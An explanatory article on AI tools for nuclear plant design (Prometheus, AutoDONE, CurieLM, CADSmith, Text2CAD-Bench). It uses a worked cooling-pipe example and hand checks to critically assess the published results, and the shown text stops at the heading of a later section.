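# Semi-autonomous AI design tools for nuclear power plants: from written specifications to CAD models and simulation inputs

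## How a written specification becomes a safety calculation

Semi-autonomous AI design tools for nuclear power plants take a written specification and carry out several of the engineering steps that follow. Some choose equipment or produce three-dimensional geometry. Others write input files for physics simulations or draft documents for the regulator. Most are built around a language model, an AI system that has learned to predict text and can also write program code and structured files. People are meant to approve the results before anyone relies on them.

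AI design tools appeal to nuclear engineers because a plant's design exists largely as text and numbers, which people copy by hand from one document or program to the next. Argonne National Laboratory, a US Department of Energy laboratory, describes teams that work in separate systems and keep key knowledge in static, disconnected formats, so that each new reactor design starts essentially from scratch. Each transfer takes time and can introduce a wrong number.

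### A cooling-water pipe, from requirement to safety report

Suppose that a heat exchanger must remove 5 megawatts of heat after the reactor shuts down, and that a pipe brings it cooling water. A systems engineer writes the requirement: remove 5 MW with water that enters at 30 °C and leaves at no more than 40 °C. (The plant is imaginary; the pipe sizes are standard ones.) The requirement already fixes the flow of water, because the heat removed equals the mass flow times the specific heat of water times the temperature rise:

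flow = 5,000,000 W ÷ (4,180 J/kg·°C × 10 °C) ≈ 120 kg/s

The systems engineer decides the heat load and the temperature limits. If the river is warmer in August than the engineer assumed, every later step will use the wrong temperature, even if the arithmetic is correct.

A piping engineer then picks a pipe size. If the project limits water speed to 3 metres per second (m/s) to reduce erosion and vibration, a standard 8-inch pipe is too small because the water would move at 3.7 m/s. A 10-inch pipe has an outside diameter of 273 mm and, with the usual wall thickness, an inside diameter of 254.5 mm, which lowers the water speed to 2.4 m/s. The engineer also chooses the material, wall thickness and design standard.

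Next, a designer routes the pipe through the building and produces a CAD model, a computer description of the geometry from which engineers make drawings and analysis models. The designer decides where the bends and supports go and checks that a welder can reach the joints, and colleagues responsible for the neighbouring walls and cables have to agree. The CAD program is built on a geometry kernel, a software library that computes solids exactly and can report their dimensions, volume and validity (for instance, whether the surfaces close without gaps). For this pipe, it should report about 7.7 litres of steel per metre, so a designer who had entered the wrong wall thickness could catch the mistake by checking the volume.

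CAD programs mostly represent a solid by its surface, a closed set of faces and edges that separates inside from outside. Many radiation codes need solids built from simple shapes, so our pipe becomes a large cylinder minus a smaller one, cut off by two planes. Both methods describe a straight pipe exactly. A valve body with blended, curved surfaces is easy to represent by its surface but awkward to build from simple shapes, so somebody has to simplify it and decide what to leave out.

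A physics code runs on an analysis model, which consists of simplified geometry, materials, loads and boundary conditions. One pipe may need several such models. To calculate flow, a thermal-hydraulics analyst treats the pipe as a chain of segments, each with a length, inside diameter, change in height, roughness and allowance for bends. To check whether the pipe would survive an earthquake, a stress analyst treats it as beams between supports or, where a branch joins, divides the metal into a mesh of thousands of small cells on which the code solves its equations. A finer mesh usually gives a more accurate answer but takes longer to run. The analysts also choose the conditions to simulate. Safety analyses commonly assume that one important component has failed, so the flow analyst may model one of two pumps as out of service.

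The analyst now writes the input file, the structured text that specifies what the simulation code should calculate. Many engineers still call it an "input deck". One widely used family of codes is MOOSE. *INL Enlists NVIDIA on 'PROMETHEUS' AI Effort to Halve Nuclear Deployment Timelines*, published by POWER, describes it as an open-source framework for modelling reactors and fuel. Separate applications built on MOOSE handle fuel performance, neutron behaviour in the core, and the flow of heat and coolant. Writing an input file involves both transcription and judgement, and it is hard to tell from the file which produced a given value. A roughness value, for example, may come from a datasheet or from the analyst's experience.

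For 100 metres of straight, clean steel pipe, the calculated friction loss is about 16 kilopascals. The analyst adds the losses from the bends, valves and heat exchanger, compares the total with what the remaining pump can deliver, and concludes that at least 120 kg/s still flows. If the analyst had entered the outside diameter, 273 mm, instead of the inside diameter, the code would have run normally and returned about 11 kilopascals, roughly 30 per cent too low. The pump would then have appeared to have more margin than it has.

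Finally, a licensing engineer states in the safety analysis report that the system delivers at least 120 kg/s with one pump out of service, and cites the calculation. The applicant uses this report to show the regulator that the plant meets its safety requirements. POWER notes that such reports typically accompany applications for construction permits and operating licences, and that they are slow and expensive to prepare because this requires compiling safety data and language from many sources. The applicant is responsible for the statement about flow, and the regulator, who decides whether to accept it, may never open the input file.

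### Code verification, validation and design verification

Engineers use three similar terms for the checks on this work, and the differences matter for anyone who reads claims about AI tools.

Code verification checks whether a simulation code solves its equations correctly. For example, slow, smooth flow in a round pipe has an exact solution, in which the pressure loss is 128μLQ/(πD⁴), where μ is the viscosity, L the pipe length, Q the volume flow rate and D the inside diameter. A developer runs the code on that case, compares the result with the formula rather than with measurements from a real pipe, and confirms that the difference shrinks at the expected rate as the mesh cells get smaller.

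Validation compares a model with measurements to show that it represents the physical system well enough for its intended use. A laboratory might pump water round a loop of 10-inch pipe with several bends, measure the pressure loss at a range of speeds, and find that the model's predictions are within 5 per cent of the measurements at every speed. That would be good enough for judging a pump's margin with cold water, but it would be little evidence that the model is accurate for boiling water in the same pipe.

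Nuclear quality rules require design verification, in which people who did not make the design check the design itself. Here a second engineer uses the requirement and the drawings to calculate the flow and pressure loss independently, then judges whether the pipe and pump are adequate.

The first two checks would not catch the mistyped diameter, because the code solves its equations correctly and the model agrees with experiments. The analyst described a different pipe, and only the second engineer could notice that. A developer's report that an AI tool produced an input file that ran to completion shows only that the code could read the file, which is less than any of the three checks establishes.

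### Where language models enter the chain

A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. If asked for an input file, it writes one from patterns in its training data and may invent a keyword or a plausible roughness value. Developers can make the model more useful by adding retrieval, in which software looks up passages in a document collection, such as the code's manual or the plant's specifications, and gives them to the model before it answers. They can also build an agent, in which the model repeatedly calls a tool, reads the result and decides the next step. An agent could write the pipe's input file, run the code, read an error message about a missing boundary condition and repair the file, but it would receive no error message about the diameter.

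Some tools therefore first put the extracted values into an intermediate representation, which is a structured, readable record that a person can check before the software uses it to write an input file. For the pipe, this might be a table of its length, inside diameter and roughness, with the page each number came from.

*Exploring the Capabilities of the Frontier Large Language Models for Nuclear Energy* (Almeldein, Alnaggar and colleagues, 2025) describes an early trial that predates most of these additions. On 1 May 2025, fourteen teams at Oak Ridge National Laboratory spent the day trying ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and other general models on nuclear problems. The models did well at surveying literature and planning workflows, but no team produced production-ready code, and teams working with restricted codes such as SCALE and MCNP could not get functional inputs. Those models are long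 out of date, but a better model would not remove the restrictions on those codes and their data.

US agencies have been writing "super intelligence" instead of "AI" since autumn 2026. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that an executive order of 29 September directed the change, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Super Intelligence* confirms that the new term refers to the same technologies.

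### Semi-autonomous design and the Prometheus project

A semi-autonomous tool carries out several design steps by itself but stops at set approval points until a named person accepts the result. For the pipe, a tool might read the requirement, propose the 10-inch size and stop for the piping engineer's approval. It might then build the CAD model, extract the values for the flow calculation and stop for the analyst's approval before writing the input file and running the calculation.

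Even with a person in the loop, the chance of catching an error depends heavily on where the tool stops for review. An analyst who sees "inside diameter: 273 mm" next to the drawing has a fair chance of catching the error, but has little reason to doubt the result if the tool shows only a final pressure loss of 11 kilopascals.

Idaho National Laboratory (INL), the Department of Energy's main nuclear energy laboratory, calls one of its goals "semiautonomous design." INL's *Grand Challenges* describes an effort that would join existing INL software: DeepLynx to carry data from one design stage to the next, MOOSE for fast approximate simulations, tools that mesh CAD models automatically, and Alchemy for what the laboratory calls autonomous CAD. INL's *Super Intelligence And Autonomous Systems For Nuclear Energy* adds the aims of automating three-dimensional building models and creating systems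 through which regulators could comment early on design documents and simulations. INL is much more specific there about software than about which decisions would stay with engineers.

Its director, John Wagner, described a more ambitious project, Prometheus, to a House energy subcommittee on 7 January 2026 (*Testimony of Dr. John C. Wagner*, 2026). The project aims to demonstrate an autonomous reactor that AI systems would design, analyse, manufacture and operate "with minimal human intervention". The safety analysis would also be autonomous. Taken literally, this would remove most of the approval points from the pipe's history, but Wagner may not have meant it literally. Elsewhere in the testimony he says that engineers and AI tools will work together on reactor design and licensing, and that licensed operators and experienced engineering staff will keep ultimate responsibility for plant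 safety.

The wording had changed six weeks later, when Idaho National Laboratory (2026) announced a partnership with the chip maker NVIDIA and said that Prometheus would use AI to design, license, build and operate reactors "with human-in-the-loop workflows". The laboratory has used that phrase since. It is more cautious, but it does not specify who approves what, or at which step.

Prometheus is part of the Genesis Mission, a federal programme that President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The White House, in *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI* (2025), presented the programme as a way to speed up scientific research by uniting the national laboratories' scientists, supercomputers and data in one system. In July 2026 the Department of Energy selected Prometheus for $60 million over three years, the largest of 278 awards, according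 to World Nuclear News' *Prometheus project selected for federal support* (2026). The department still had to negotiate terms with the winners, and Idaho National Laboratory's *Genesis Mission funds AI innovation to speed up safe, affordable nuclear energy* (2026) adds that the sum depends on appropriations by Congress. The project has 32 partners, including four national laboratories and several reactor developers, and reports more than $200 million in industry cost share and another $30 million in industry capital.

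The targets vary considerably by source. The first row below is INL's general estimate for AI and digital engineering, and the other rows concern Prometheus.

| Source | Time | Cost or staff |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho National Laboratory, *Grand Challenges* | Deployment schedules up to 21% shorter | Cost of advanced nuclear about 20% lower |
| Wagner, January 2026 | Schedule up to five times faster | Multi-billion-dollar savings |
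| Idaho National Laboratory, February 2026 | Schedule at least twice as fast | Operating costs more than 50% lower |
| Argonne National Laboratory | Design and licensing 10 times faster, manufacturing 3 times faster, overall deployment 50% shorter | Operating staff needs 50% lower |

On a ten-year project, cutting the time by 21 per cent would leave almost eight years, doubling the speed would leave five, and increasing it fivefold would leave two. Argonne's figures are compatible, because a tenfold speedup in design and licensing might not much shorten the time it takes to pour concrete. But these are all targets and estimates, not measured savings on a completed reactor.

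The laboratories have demonstrated only the middle of this process, from geometry to calculated result. Wagner told Congress that INL, Oak Ridge and Argonne had shown a conceptual design tool that generates three-dimensional CAD models, builds input files for simulations that combine several kinds of physics, runs the simulations and displays the results "with significant automation". He also said that the research was at an early stage and that many functions needed further automation. INL and industry partners had begun to automate parts of the safety documents that the Department of Energy requires for its own nuclear facilities, with human engineers still leading the work. In early feedback, INL's programmers reported working more than twice as fast on tasks such as writing tests and documentation for MOOSE-based codes.

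Argonne National Laboratory lists four milestones for the Prometheus team. Two of them, a digital twin (a virtual replica) of an operating reactor and AI control of a simulated small reactor, concern running reactors. The other two concern design. The team cut the time for an engineering analysis from days to hours, and it produced AI-designed hardware that went into an active test reactor. The hardware is potentially more interesting, because a part presumably has to pass review before it enters a working reactor. Argonne does not identify the part or the analysis, or describe how engineers checked either one, so it is hard to give either much weight as evidence about design tools.

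## From requirements to chosen equipment: a fuel-plant study and AutoDONE

The cooling-water pipe began as a requirement that a systems engineer wrote by hand, and most plant designs still begin that way. *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Engineering as Enablers for System Engineering* (Sinha Roy, Suyderhoud and Crowder, 2026) surveys how several industries use AI to define requirements and trace them through a design. It finds that creating requirements is still mainly manual work.

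Engineers have published early tests of AI tools for extracting requirements from a specification and for finding equipment that meets them.

### Requirements for a mixed-oxide fuel plant

In *Transforming Systems Engineering in Nuclear Projects with Generative AI*, Bourdon, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) tested a requirements tool at Assystem, a French engineering company. They tested it on a factory that makes mixed-oxide fuel from uranium and plutonium, using public documents about a US plant because its design is close to current French projects. The tool relies on CurieLM, a small language model based on Mistral 7B and trained further on texts about nuclear topics.

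The team used a language model to write the specification it started from. The model drafted a design specification from a chapter of the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety guide for such plants, drafted a second document with the help of a description of a similar plant, and merged the two chapter by chapter. Bourdon and colleagues call the result "validated" but do not explain who validated it or against what. The test therefore provides little evidence of how the tool would handle a real project's specification, which is likely to be longer and messier.

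The software then splits the text into chunks. CurieLM picks out the chunks that contain requirements, lists the requirements and sorts them into functional ones (what the plant must do) and non-functional ones (how well, safely or reliably it must do it). A requirements engineer then accepts or rejects each entry.

For each accepted entry, the engineer selects writing rules published by the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE). CurieLM checks the requirement against these rules and proposes a new wording, and the engineer either uses it or keeps the original.

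In the last step, CurieLM allocates each requirement to the parts of the plant it affects. It works down the product breakdown structure, a hierarchical list of systems and subsystems. If a requirement applies to a system, CurieLM then checks that system's subsystems, and so on to the lowest level. It gives a reason for each allocation, and the engineer reviews the resulting matrix before exporting it to a modelling tool.

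For the rewording step, the team began with twenty INCOSE rules but dropped several because CurieLM's rewordings strayed so far from the source that the team counted them as hallucinations (content the model had invented). One of the dropped rules requires a unit for every number, and another forbids open-ended phrases such as "etc." If a specification ends a list with "etc.", a model that has to remove it without asking the author must either cut the list short or make up the missing items.

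To measure the time saved, Bourdon and colleagues asked one systems engineer to do the same work by hand, starting from a 16-page specification.

| Task | Engineer alone | With CurieLM | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract and classify requirements | 8.5 hours | 1 hour | 88% |
| Reword them to the INCOSE rules | 16 hours | 2 hours | 87% |
| Enter them in the modelling tool and allocate them | 7.5 hours | 2.5 hours | 66% |

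The rows add up to 32 hours by hand (the authors print 31.5) and 5.5 hours with the tool, nearly six times faster, but the authors' discussion puts the gain at only two or three times. The study used one engineer and one short document, so any of these figures could easily be off. The authors also do not separate the time the software ran from the time the engineer spent checking. If the hour for extraction includes the check, the engineer had less than 40 seconds for each of the 94 requirements that CurieLM proposed.

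The evidence on quality is weaker. Bourdon and colleagues mostly judged it by counting how many extracted requirements survived review. Reviewers approved 56 of CurieLM's 94 requirements and 73 of the 159 entries in a comparison list, and discarded the rest. The authors label the comparison list "conventional" but attribute it in the text to an extraction tool, so it is unclear whether the counts include the engineer's own reading.

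CurieLM had a higher share of its entries approved, 60 per cent against 46 per cent, but its list contained 17 fewer approved requirements. The study has no reference list that would show how many it missed. Some of the difference may arise because CurieLM combined several requirements into single entries. One entry covered the marking of containers, their inspection, deliveries of plutonium oxide and the storage needed to keep production going. An engineer would have to split that entry before anyone could test the plant against it.

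In the abstract, the authors claim a gain in quality, based on feedback from requirements engineers. But in the discussion, they write that the AI results were generally less precise and of lower quality than the engineer's, that the engineer had to rework the model's output in all cases, and that the AI saved no time on some tasks. The discussion seems more reliable because it fits the detailed examples.

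The engineer also reviews only the lines that CurieLM proposes, and so won't see any requirement it left out. Someone has to read the specification to find those omissions, which uses up part of the time saved.

### How AutoDONE selects equipment

Once the requirements are settled, the project has to find a pump, a valve and a heat exchanger that meet them. *Autonomous Design Optimization for Nuclear Energy (AutoDONE)* (Sinha Roy, 2026) presents a proof of concept from Idaho National Laboratory that uses agents to do this. Selecting and buying equipment can take several months to more than a year, and projects tend to judge each component separately and on its purchase price.

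Sinha Roy gives the example of a project that spends most of its budget on a reliable chiller and storage tank and connects them with a cheap pump. The pump keeps failing, and each failure stops the whole system. AutoDONE is meant to expose such problems by simulating the complete system over its service life before anyone buys equipment.

The user supplies an outline of the system and its overall requirements, such as the flow and the pressure rise. A coordinating program, the orchestrator, turns these into specifications for each component. For a heat exchanger it calculates the heat load from the flow, the reverse of the calculation in the pipe example. It then hands the work to four kinds of agent:

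- Search agents, one for each type of component, look through a local catalogue, a database or the web. They extract specifications from product information and return a ranked list with reasons.
- An optimisation agent tries every combination of candidates, throws out those that fail a physical check, calculates a cost for the rest and ranks them.
- Behaviour-modelling agents, again one for each type of component, describe the selected equipment as a small set of states, such as normal operation, degraded operation, failure and maintenance, with a rate or probability for each change of state. They build these models in EMRALD, the laboratory's own software.
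- A simulation agent joins the component models and runs them forward through many random histories (a Monte Carlo simulation). A valve that sticks shut can strain the pump, and a loss of electrical power can stop everything at once.

Sinha Roy uses language models to search and to extract numbers from text. The cost and feasibility formulas are ordinary engineering equations, and the possible states of each component come from engineering design and data published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). This division is sensible because a fixed formula always gives the same answer for the same inputs and a reviewer can inspect it.

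It does not protect against a wrong input, as the mistyped pipe diameter showed. The division is also incomplete, because where the NRC has no data for a component, the simulation relies on what Sinha Roy calls the model's "engineering judgement".

When a manufacturer's page lacks a value, the language model may estimate it. The optimisation agent then penalises any combination that relies on estimates and flags it for the user. The penalty lowers the combination's ranking but does not remove it, so the penalty is of little use when every candidate relies on estimates.

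After the ranking, AutoDONE stops and shows the user the three cheapest combinations. The user can select one, ask for a different combination, or request corrections. The remaining agents build and simulate a combination only after the user selects it. Sinha Roy put the decision here because this step commits the design. Sinha Roy describes no approval point for the earlier step in which the orchestrator translates the system's requirements into component specifications. A mistake in that translation would reach all the search agents.

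### The cooling-loop test

Sinha Roy tried AutoDONE on a simplified version of a component cooling water system, which carries heat away from equipment around the plant. The loop had one pump, one motor-operated valve and one heat exchanger in series. All the agents used Gemma 4 31B, a language model run on the laboratory's own computers. The pump came from a small local catalogue, and the valve and heat exchanger came from a web search.

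A real system is more complicated. NRC's *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual* lists surge tanks among the system's main components, along with pumps and heat exchangers. Under the NRC's *Standard Review Plan*, reviewers examine whether the system provides enough cooling in all operating conditions and how much design margin it has. A loop with a single pump delivers nothing when that pump fails, so it could not provide enough cooling under the usual assumption that one important component is out of service. Sinha Roy chose the small loop because it uses all four kinds of agent and a person can interpret the results by hand, which seems reasonable for a first test.

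AutoDONE returned three designs, each with an estimated operating cost of $43,512 a year. They had the same valve and heat exchanger and differed only in the pump. The tool flagged all three for low data quality because the agents had not found complete specifications and had made assumptions.

None of the pumps was suitable. The loop needed a head of about 150 feet (head is pressure expressed as the height of a column of the pumped liquid). The top-ranked pump, Flowserve's DMX/DMXD, has a minimum head of more than 300 feet. Sinha Roy says only that the other two were the wrong type for the application.

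The suppliers' descriptions show that they were far off. Flowserve's *DMX Between Bearings, Axially Split, Multistage Pump* describes the top-ranked model as a high-pressure pump for pipelines, boiler feed and similar work. The distributor JMCIC's page *DVSS Nuclear Pump* lists the second-ranked model for primary coolant and reactor recirculation, meaning it drives water through the reactor itself. KSB's *Product Introduction RUV* describes the third as a customised reactor coolant pump, although AutoDONE is supposed to find off-the-shelf equipment.

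| Rank | Pump | Intended use | Upper limit of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flowserve DMX/DMXD | Pipelines, boiler feed, water injection | Head of 7,000 feet |
| 2 | Flowserve DVSS | Reactor coolant at about 300 °C | Power of 9,400 kW |
| 3 | KSB RUV | Main coolant circulation in third-generation reactors | Power of 8,000 kW |

Sinha Roy blames the small catalogue, from which the tool picked the closest match even when the specifications did not fit. The physical checks probably contributed. The ones Sinha Roy lists reject a combination if the pump head, valve size, heat-exchanger capacity, or pressure or temperature rating is insufficient. These are all minimum requirements, so a pump built to circulate water through a reactor should pass them easily, and none would reject a pump for being too powerful or made for a different job. Both faults are common enough in practice that the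 Department of Energy's *Energy Tips* (2005) advises plants to look for "misapplied, oversized, or throttled pumps".

The valve and heat exchanger were more appropriate products, but the language model had added characters to their names. It listed the valve as "Vanessa-MOV-16" and the heat exchanger as "ST-Nuclear", but "-MOV-16" and "ST-Nuclear" do not match the manufacturers' product codes. A supplier would presumably notice that no such product exists. "Nuclear" is the more worrying addition because a reader could take it to mean that the heat exchanger meets the quality rules for equipment in nuclear plants.

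The right decision at the approval point was therefore to reject all three designs. The display gave little help with this, since the costs and warnings were identical for all three. A pump specialist would have seen the problem at once, but a user inclined to trust the software (a tendency known as automation bias) might well have chosen the first option.

Sinha Roy selected the first option, and the agents then simulated 1,000 ten-year missions with an unsuitable pump. Sinha Roy checked the output by hand and judged the reliability and availability figures reasonable, but the costs from both the optimisation and simulation agents significantly too low. Sinha Roy thought the likely cause was an error in the prompts and calculation logic, not a hallucination. If so, at least part of the fault lay in the fixed calculations, which were supposed to be the dependable part of the tool.

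The reasonable reliability figures are weaker evidence than they look. The failure rates come largely from NRC averages for each type of component, so the simulation would probably have given similar results for a suitable pump.

### A hand check of the cost

A user could have tested the $43,512 without seeing any of AutoDONE's code. The optimisation agent assumes that the loop runs for all 8,760 hours of the year and that electricity costs $0.10 per kilowatt-hour. If the whole sum pays for electricity, the average power is:

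$43,512 ÷ ($0.10/kWh × 8,760 h) ≈ 49.7 kW

If the sum includes anything else, such as maintenance, the power is lower still.

The electrical power that a pump needs is P = ρgQH/η, where ρ is the density of the liquid, g is the acceleration due to gravity, Q is the volume flow rate, H is the head and η is the combined efficiency of the pump and motor. A head of 150 feet is 45.7 metres. With water and an assumed efficiency of 70 per cent, the flow that matches 49.7 kW is:

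Q = (49,700 W × 0.70) ÷ (1,000 kg/m³ × 9.81 m/s² × 45.7 m) ≈ 0.078 m³/s

That is 78 litres per second, or about 1,230 US gallons per minute (gpm). The US-unit formula in Reliable Plant's *How to optimize industrial pumping systems* gives the same result. Efficiencies of 60 and 80 per cent would give 66 and 89 litres per second. If the flow entered at the start of the run is clearly above this range, the cost is too low.

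One US plant's safety analysis report, the NRC's *FSAR Chapter 9*, lists three service water pumps, each delivering 8,000 gpm at a head of 140 feet. At the same efficiency and electricity price, each pump would draw about 300 kW and cost roughly $264,000 a year to run continuously. Service water is a different system from component cooling water, so this does not prove that AutoDONE's figure is wrong, but it does show that $43,512 would pay for a year's electricity for only a fairly small pump.

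The same formula casts doubt on the three identical costs. Sinha Roy says the choice of pump has little effect because the user has already fixed the flow. But three pumps of such different designs are unlikely to have the same efficiency in this loop. Costs that agree to the dollar suggest that the optimisation agent used the same head and efficiency for all three pumps.

That could be a large error for the top-ranked pump. If the pump produces 300 feet of head and a valve throttles away the surplus, the motor still has to supply the power for 300 feet. At the same flow and efficiency, the power doubles to about 99 kW and the annual cost to about $87,000. This may partly explain the underestimate that Sinha Roy noticed.

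Even a user who knew little about pumps would also have seen a warning sign in the 49.7 kW figure. Flowserve makes its reactor coolant pump in sizes up to 9,400 kW, almost 190 times the power implied by the estimate. Some models are smaller, but a gap that large is a good reason to ask what the pump is for.

### Where the 80 per cent saving comes from

Sinha Roy writes that AutoDONE is meant to shorten initial design by about 80 per cent and design changes by 50 per cent, but both figures are projections. Design engineers at nuclear facilities told Sinha Roy that a complex subsystem takes three to six months to go from a conceptual design (about 20 per cent complete) to a final one (about 90 per cent complete). Sinha Roy expects the tool, once fully deployed and validated, to cut three months of this work to two weeks, a saving of nearly 84 per cent, and to cut a design change from two weeks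 to one.

The demonstration did show that a single run takes minutes. Comparing that with three months is generous to AutoDONE, which only selects components and simulates their performance. Taking a subsystem to its final design also involves working out connections and interfaces, and redrawing and rewriting documents at each revision. In the cooling-loop test, an engineer would still have had to find a suitable pump, confirm the product codes and correct the costs.

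Sinha Roy plans to review every agent's logic and calculations, add a separate agent to verify the results, and extend the tool to systems with backup equipment and customised components. The next steps are to validate AutoDONE on a real system and have nuclear design engineers evaluate it independently. If they time the work, they should include the hours spent finding and replacing equipment like the oversized pump.

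## From text to solid geometry: CADSmith and Text2CAD-Bench

Once an engineer has approved the equipment, somebody has to model it. For the cooling-water pipe, this means turning "273 mm outside diameter, 254.5 mm inside diameter" into a CAD model. Researchers have built several systems that generate CAD models from written descriptions, mostly for small mechanical parts.

### Why language models write CAD code

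A language model could describe a shape directly, for example as a long list of triangles. Most current systems have it write a short program instead, and a geometry kernel builds the solid from that program. Many use CadQuery, a Python library for CAD. The pipe needs only a few lines:

```python
import cadquery as cq

outside_diameter = 273.0  # mm
inside_diameter = 254.5   # mm
length = 1000.0           # mm

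pipe = (
    cq.Workplane("XY")
    .circle(outside_diameter / 2)
    .circle(inside_diameter / 2)
    .extrude(length)
)
```

A reviewer can check the two named diameters against the specification, which would be tedious with a list of triangles. If the wall thickness changes, an engineer edits one number and runs the script again. Running the same script with the same library version should produce the same solid, so a second engineer can rebuild what the first one approved. The language model may write a different script if given the same prompt again, so a project needs to keep the script as well as the prompt.

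The script also records how the part was made. *CADFS* (Pyatov, Bobrovskikh and colleagues, 2026) explains that engineers usually design a part as a sequence of operations, such as sketching a profile and extruding it, and go back to change earlier steps. It also points out a weakness in CadQuery scripts, which may identify an edge by its position in a list ("the third edge"). After a small change, a different edge may be third, and the script could round off the wrong one. A reviewer who approves a new dimension should therefore look at the rebuilt part too.

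Language models also seem to be better at code than at more specialised formats. *Text2CAD-Bench* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) compared CadQuery code with the command sequences used in earlier research. On parts of intermediate difficulty, GPT-5.2 failed to produce a valid shape in 20 per cent of attempts with CadQuery and 34 per cent with command sequences.

### How CADSmith builds and checks a part

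Barkley, Loghmani and Barati Farimani (2026), in *CADSmith*, present a system from Carnegie Mellon University that writes CadQuery code and then checks the resulting solid. It works in six steps:

1. A language model turns the description into a structured plan that lists the components, overall dimensions, and the number and diameter of any holes.
2. A second call to the model writes the script. Retrieval supplies relevant entries from a reference of 155 CadQuery methods, along with worked examples.
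3. Ordinary software runs the script with a limit of 60 seconds. If the script fails, the model receives the error message and advice on similar errors, and rewrites the script up to three times.
4. The geometry kernel measures the solid's volume, outer dimensions and centre of mass, counts its faces, edges and corners, and reports whether the solid is valid. An invalid solid fails automatically.
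5. A separate model that can also read images acts as judge. It receives the description, the script, the measurements and pictures of the part from three angles, and decides whether the part passes.
6. If the part fails, the model that wrote the script receives the judge's comments and tries again, up to five times.

The plan in step 1 is an intermediate representation, but CADSmith does not stop for a person to check it. Claude Sonnet writes the code and the stronger Claude Opus evaluates it, so that no model evaluates its own code. Both models come from the same developer and may still make some of the same mistakes.

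The descriptions in the test are much more complete than a typical plant requirement. One asks for a shaft coupling and gives the diameter and thickness of each flange, the positions of six bolt holes, the bore and the size of the keyway. An engineer would have to make all the sizing decisions for the cooling-water pipe before CADSmith could start.

### What CADSmith's scores measure

Barkley and colleagues wrote 100 descriptions and a correct script for each by hand. Fifty were basic shapes, 25 were engineering parts such as brackets and flanges, and 25 were complex parts. As a baseline, they gave Claude Sonnet only the description and accepted its first script. They used these measures:

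- **Execution rate** is the share of descriptions for which the system produced a script that ran.
- **Overlap**, or intersection over union, is the volume that the generated and correct parts share, divided by the volume that at least one of them fills. Identical parts score 1.
- **Surface distance**, or Chamfer distance, compares 10,000 points on each surface. The software finds the distance from each point to the nearest point on the other surface, squares it and averages the results in both directions. Identical surfaces would ideally score 0, and the unit is square millimetres.
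- **F1** combines the share of generated points that lie within 1 mm of the correct surface with the share of correct points that lie within 1 mm of the generated one. A perfect match scores 1.

| | Single pass | CADSmith without pictures | Full CADSmith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution rate | 95% | 99% | 100% |
| Median overlap | 0.8085 | 0.9563 | 0.9629 |
| Mean surface distance | 28.37 | 18.19 | 0.74 |
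| Median surface distance | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Median F1 | 0.9707 | 0.9792 | 0.9846 |

CADSmith reduced the mean surface distance from 28.37 to 0.74, but the median hardly changed. The mean fell mainly because CADSmith avoided a few very bad parts, which have a large effect on the mean because the distances are squared.

Eighty-eight parts passed the judge's first check, and the average of 0.13 rewrites per part implies that eleven others needed one rewrite and one needed two. Much of the gain in median overlap therefore probably came from the earlier steps of planning, retrieval and code repair, but the study did not test these separately.

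Pictures helped most with complex parts, where removing them raised the mean surface distance from 1.42 to 49.68. Barkley and colleagues say that simpler parts did about as well without pictures. That may be true of most of them, but at least one must have been much less accurate, because the overall mean of 18.19 without pictures implies that the simpler parts averaged between 7 and 8, compared with about 0.5 for the full system.

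The scoring software also moves and rotates each part to align it with the correct one before measuring it. This is reasonable for a standalone bracket, but in a plant, a pipe support with an accurate shape is still useless if it is half a metre from its pipe.

One defective part, a quadcopter frame made by CADSmith, passed every check. It had an overlap of 0.985 and an F1 of 0.963, and the judge accepted it at the first attempt. But there were small gaps between the arms and the central hub, and Barkley and colleagues say the frame would not have been suitable for manufacturing. CADSmith's listed measurements do not include the number of separate solids, which would have revealed the problem if the gaps cut the arms off completely.

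### Text2CAD-Bench and its difficulty levels

CADSmith's authors wrote their own test, and half of it consisted of basic shapes. Text2CAD-Bench is larger and harder, with 600 parts at four levels:

- L1 has 200 basic shapes with simple details such as a hole or a bevelled edge.
- L2 has 200 parts that combine several shapes and features.
- L3 has 100 parts that need advanced operations. A sweep moves a profile along a curved path, a loft blends one profile into another, and a shell hollows out a solid.
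- L4 has 100 parts from practical applications, including machinery, consumer products and medical devices.

Each part has one description of its appearance and another of the steps needed to build it. Three people with backgrounds in mechanical engineering and CAD wrote the examples over about four weeks, with AI help on the code. A different person reviewed each example, checking that the code ran, the shape matched both descriptions, the descriptions agreed with each other and the difficulty level was right.

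This is a better check than many datasets get, but it was probably quick. Six hundred examples in four weeks is about 30 per working day, not counting those the reviewers rejected. Wang and colleagues also give conflicting accounts of the order of work. In the main text, the descriptions come after the finished model, but in the appendix they come first. The appendix's order would be safer, because a description written afterwards could repeat a mistake in the code.

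The table shows results from the descriptions of appearance. Each model had up to three more attempts if its code failed.

| Level | GPT-5.2: no valid shape | GPT-5.2: overlap | Claude 4.5 Sonnet: no valid shape | Claude 4.5 Sonnet: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 11.1% | 0.59 | 20.3% | 0.54 |
| L2 | 20.0% | 0.50 | 43.7% | 0.48 |
| L3 | 68.0% | 0.23 | 70.0% | 0.25 |

Wang and colleagues calculated overlap only for the valid shapes. If the failures count as zero, GPT-5.2's average overlap falls to about 0.52 on L1, 0.40 on L2 and 0.07 on L3. The operations at L3 matter for piping, since a bent pipe is modeled as a sweep and a reducer between two pipe sizes often as a loft.

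Gemini 3 Flash apparently produced valid shapes much more often on L3, with a failure rate of 12.8 per cent. That figure is doubtful, because 12.8 per cent of 100 parts is not a whole number. A copying error seems likely, since the table gives the same rate for L2, where Gemini's overlap and surface distance are also identical to those of another model, GLM 4.7.

On L4, a vision model scored pictures of the valid parts. GPT-5.2 produced no valid shape for 61 per cent of the descriptions. MiniMax M2.1 had the best average score for small details, 4.45 out of 10, but failed on 81 per cent of the descriptions. Three students with engineering backgrounds scored a sample of the parts and ranked the models in broadly the same order.

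Text2CAD-Bench's overlap scores are not comparable with CADSmith's, because Text2CAD-Bench rescales parts to a common size before calculating surface distance and does not square the distances. CADSmith avoids rescaling because it gives a 10 mm box and a 100 mm box the same score. Absolute size matters in plant design, for example when an engineer is choosing between an 8-inch and a 10-inch pipe.

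### Results with newer models

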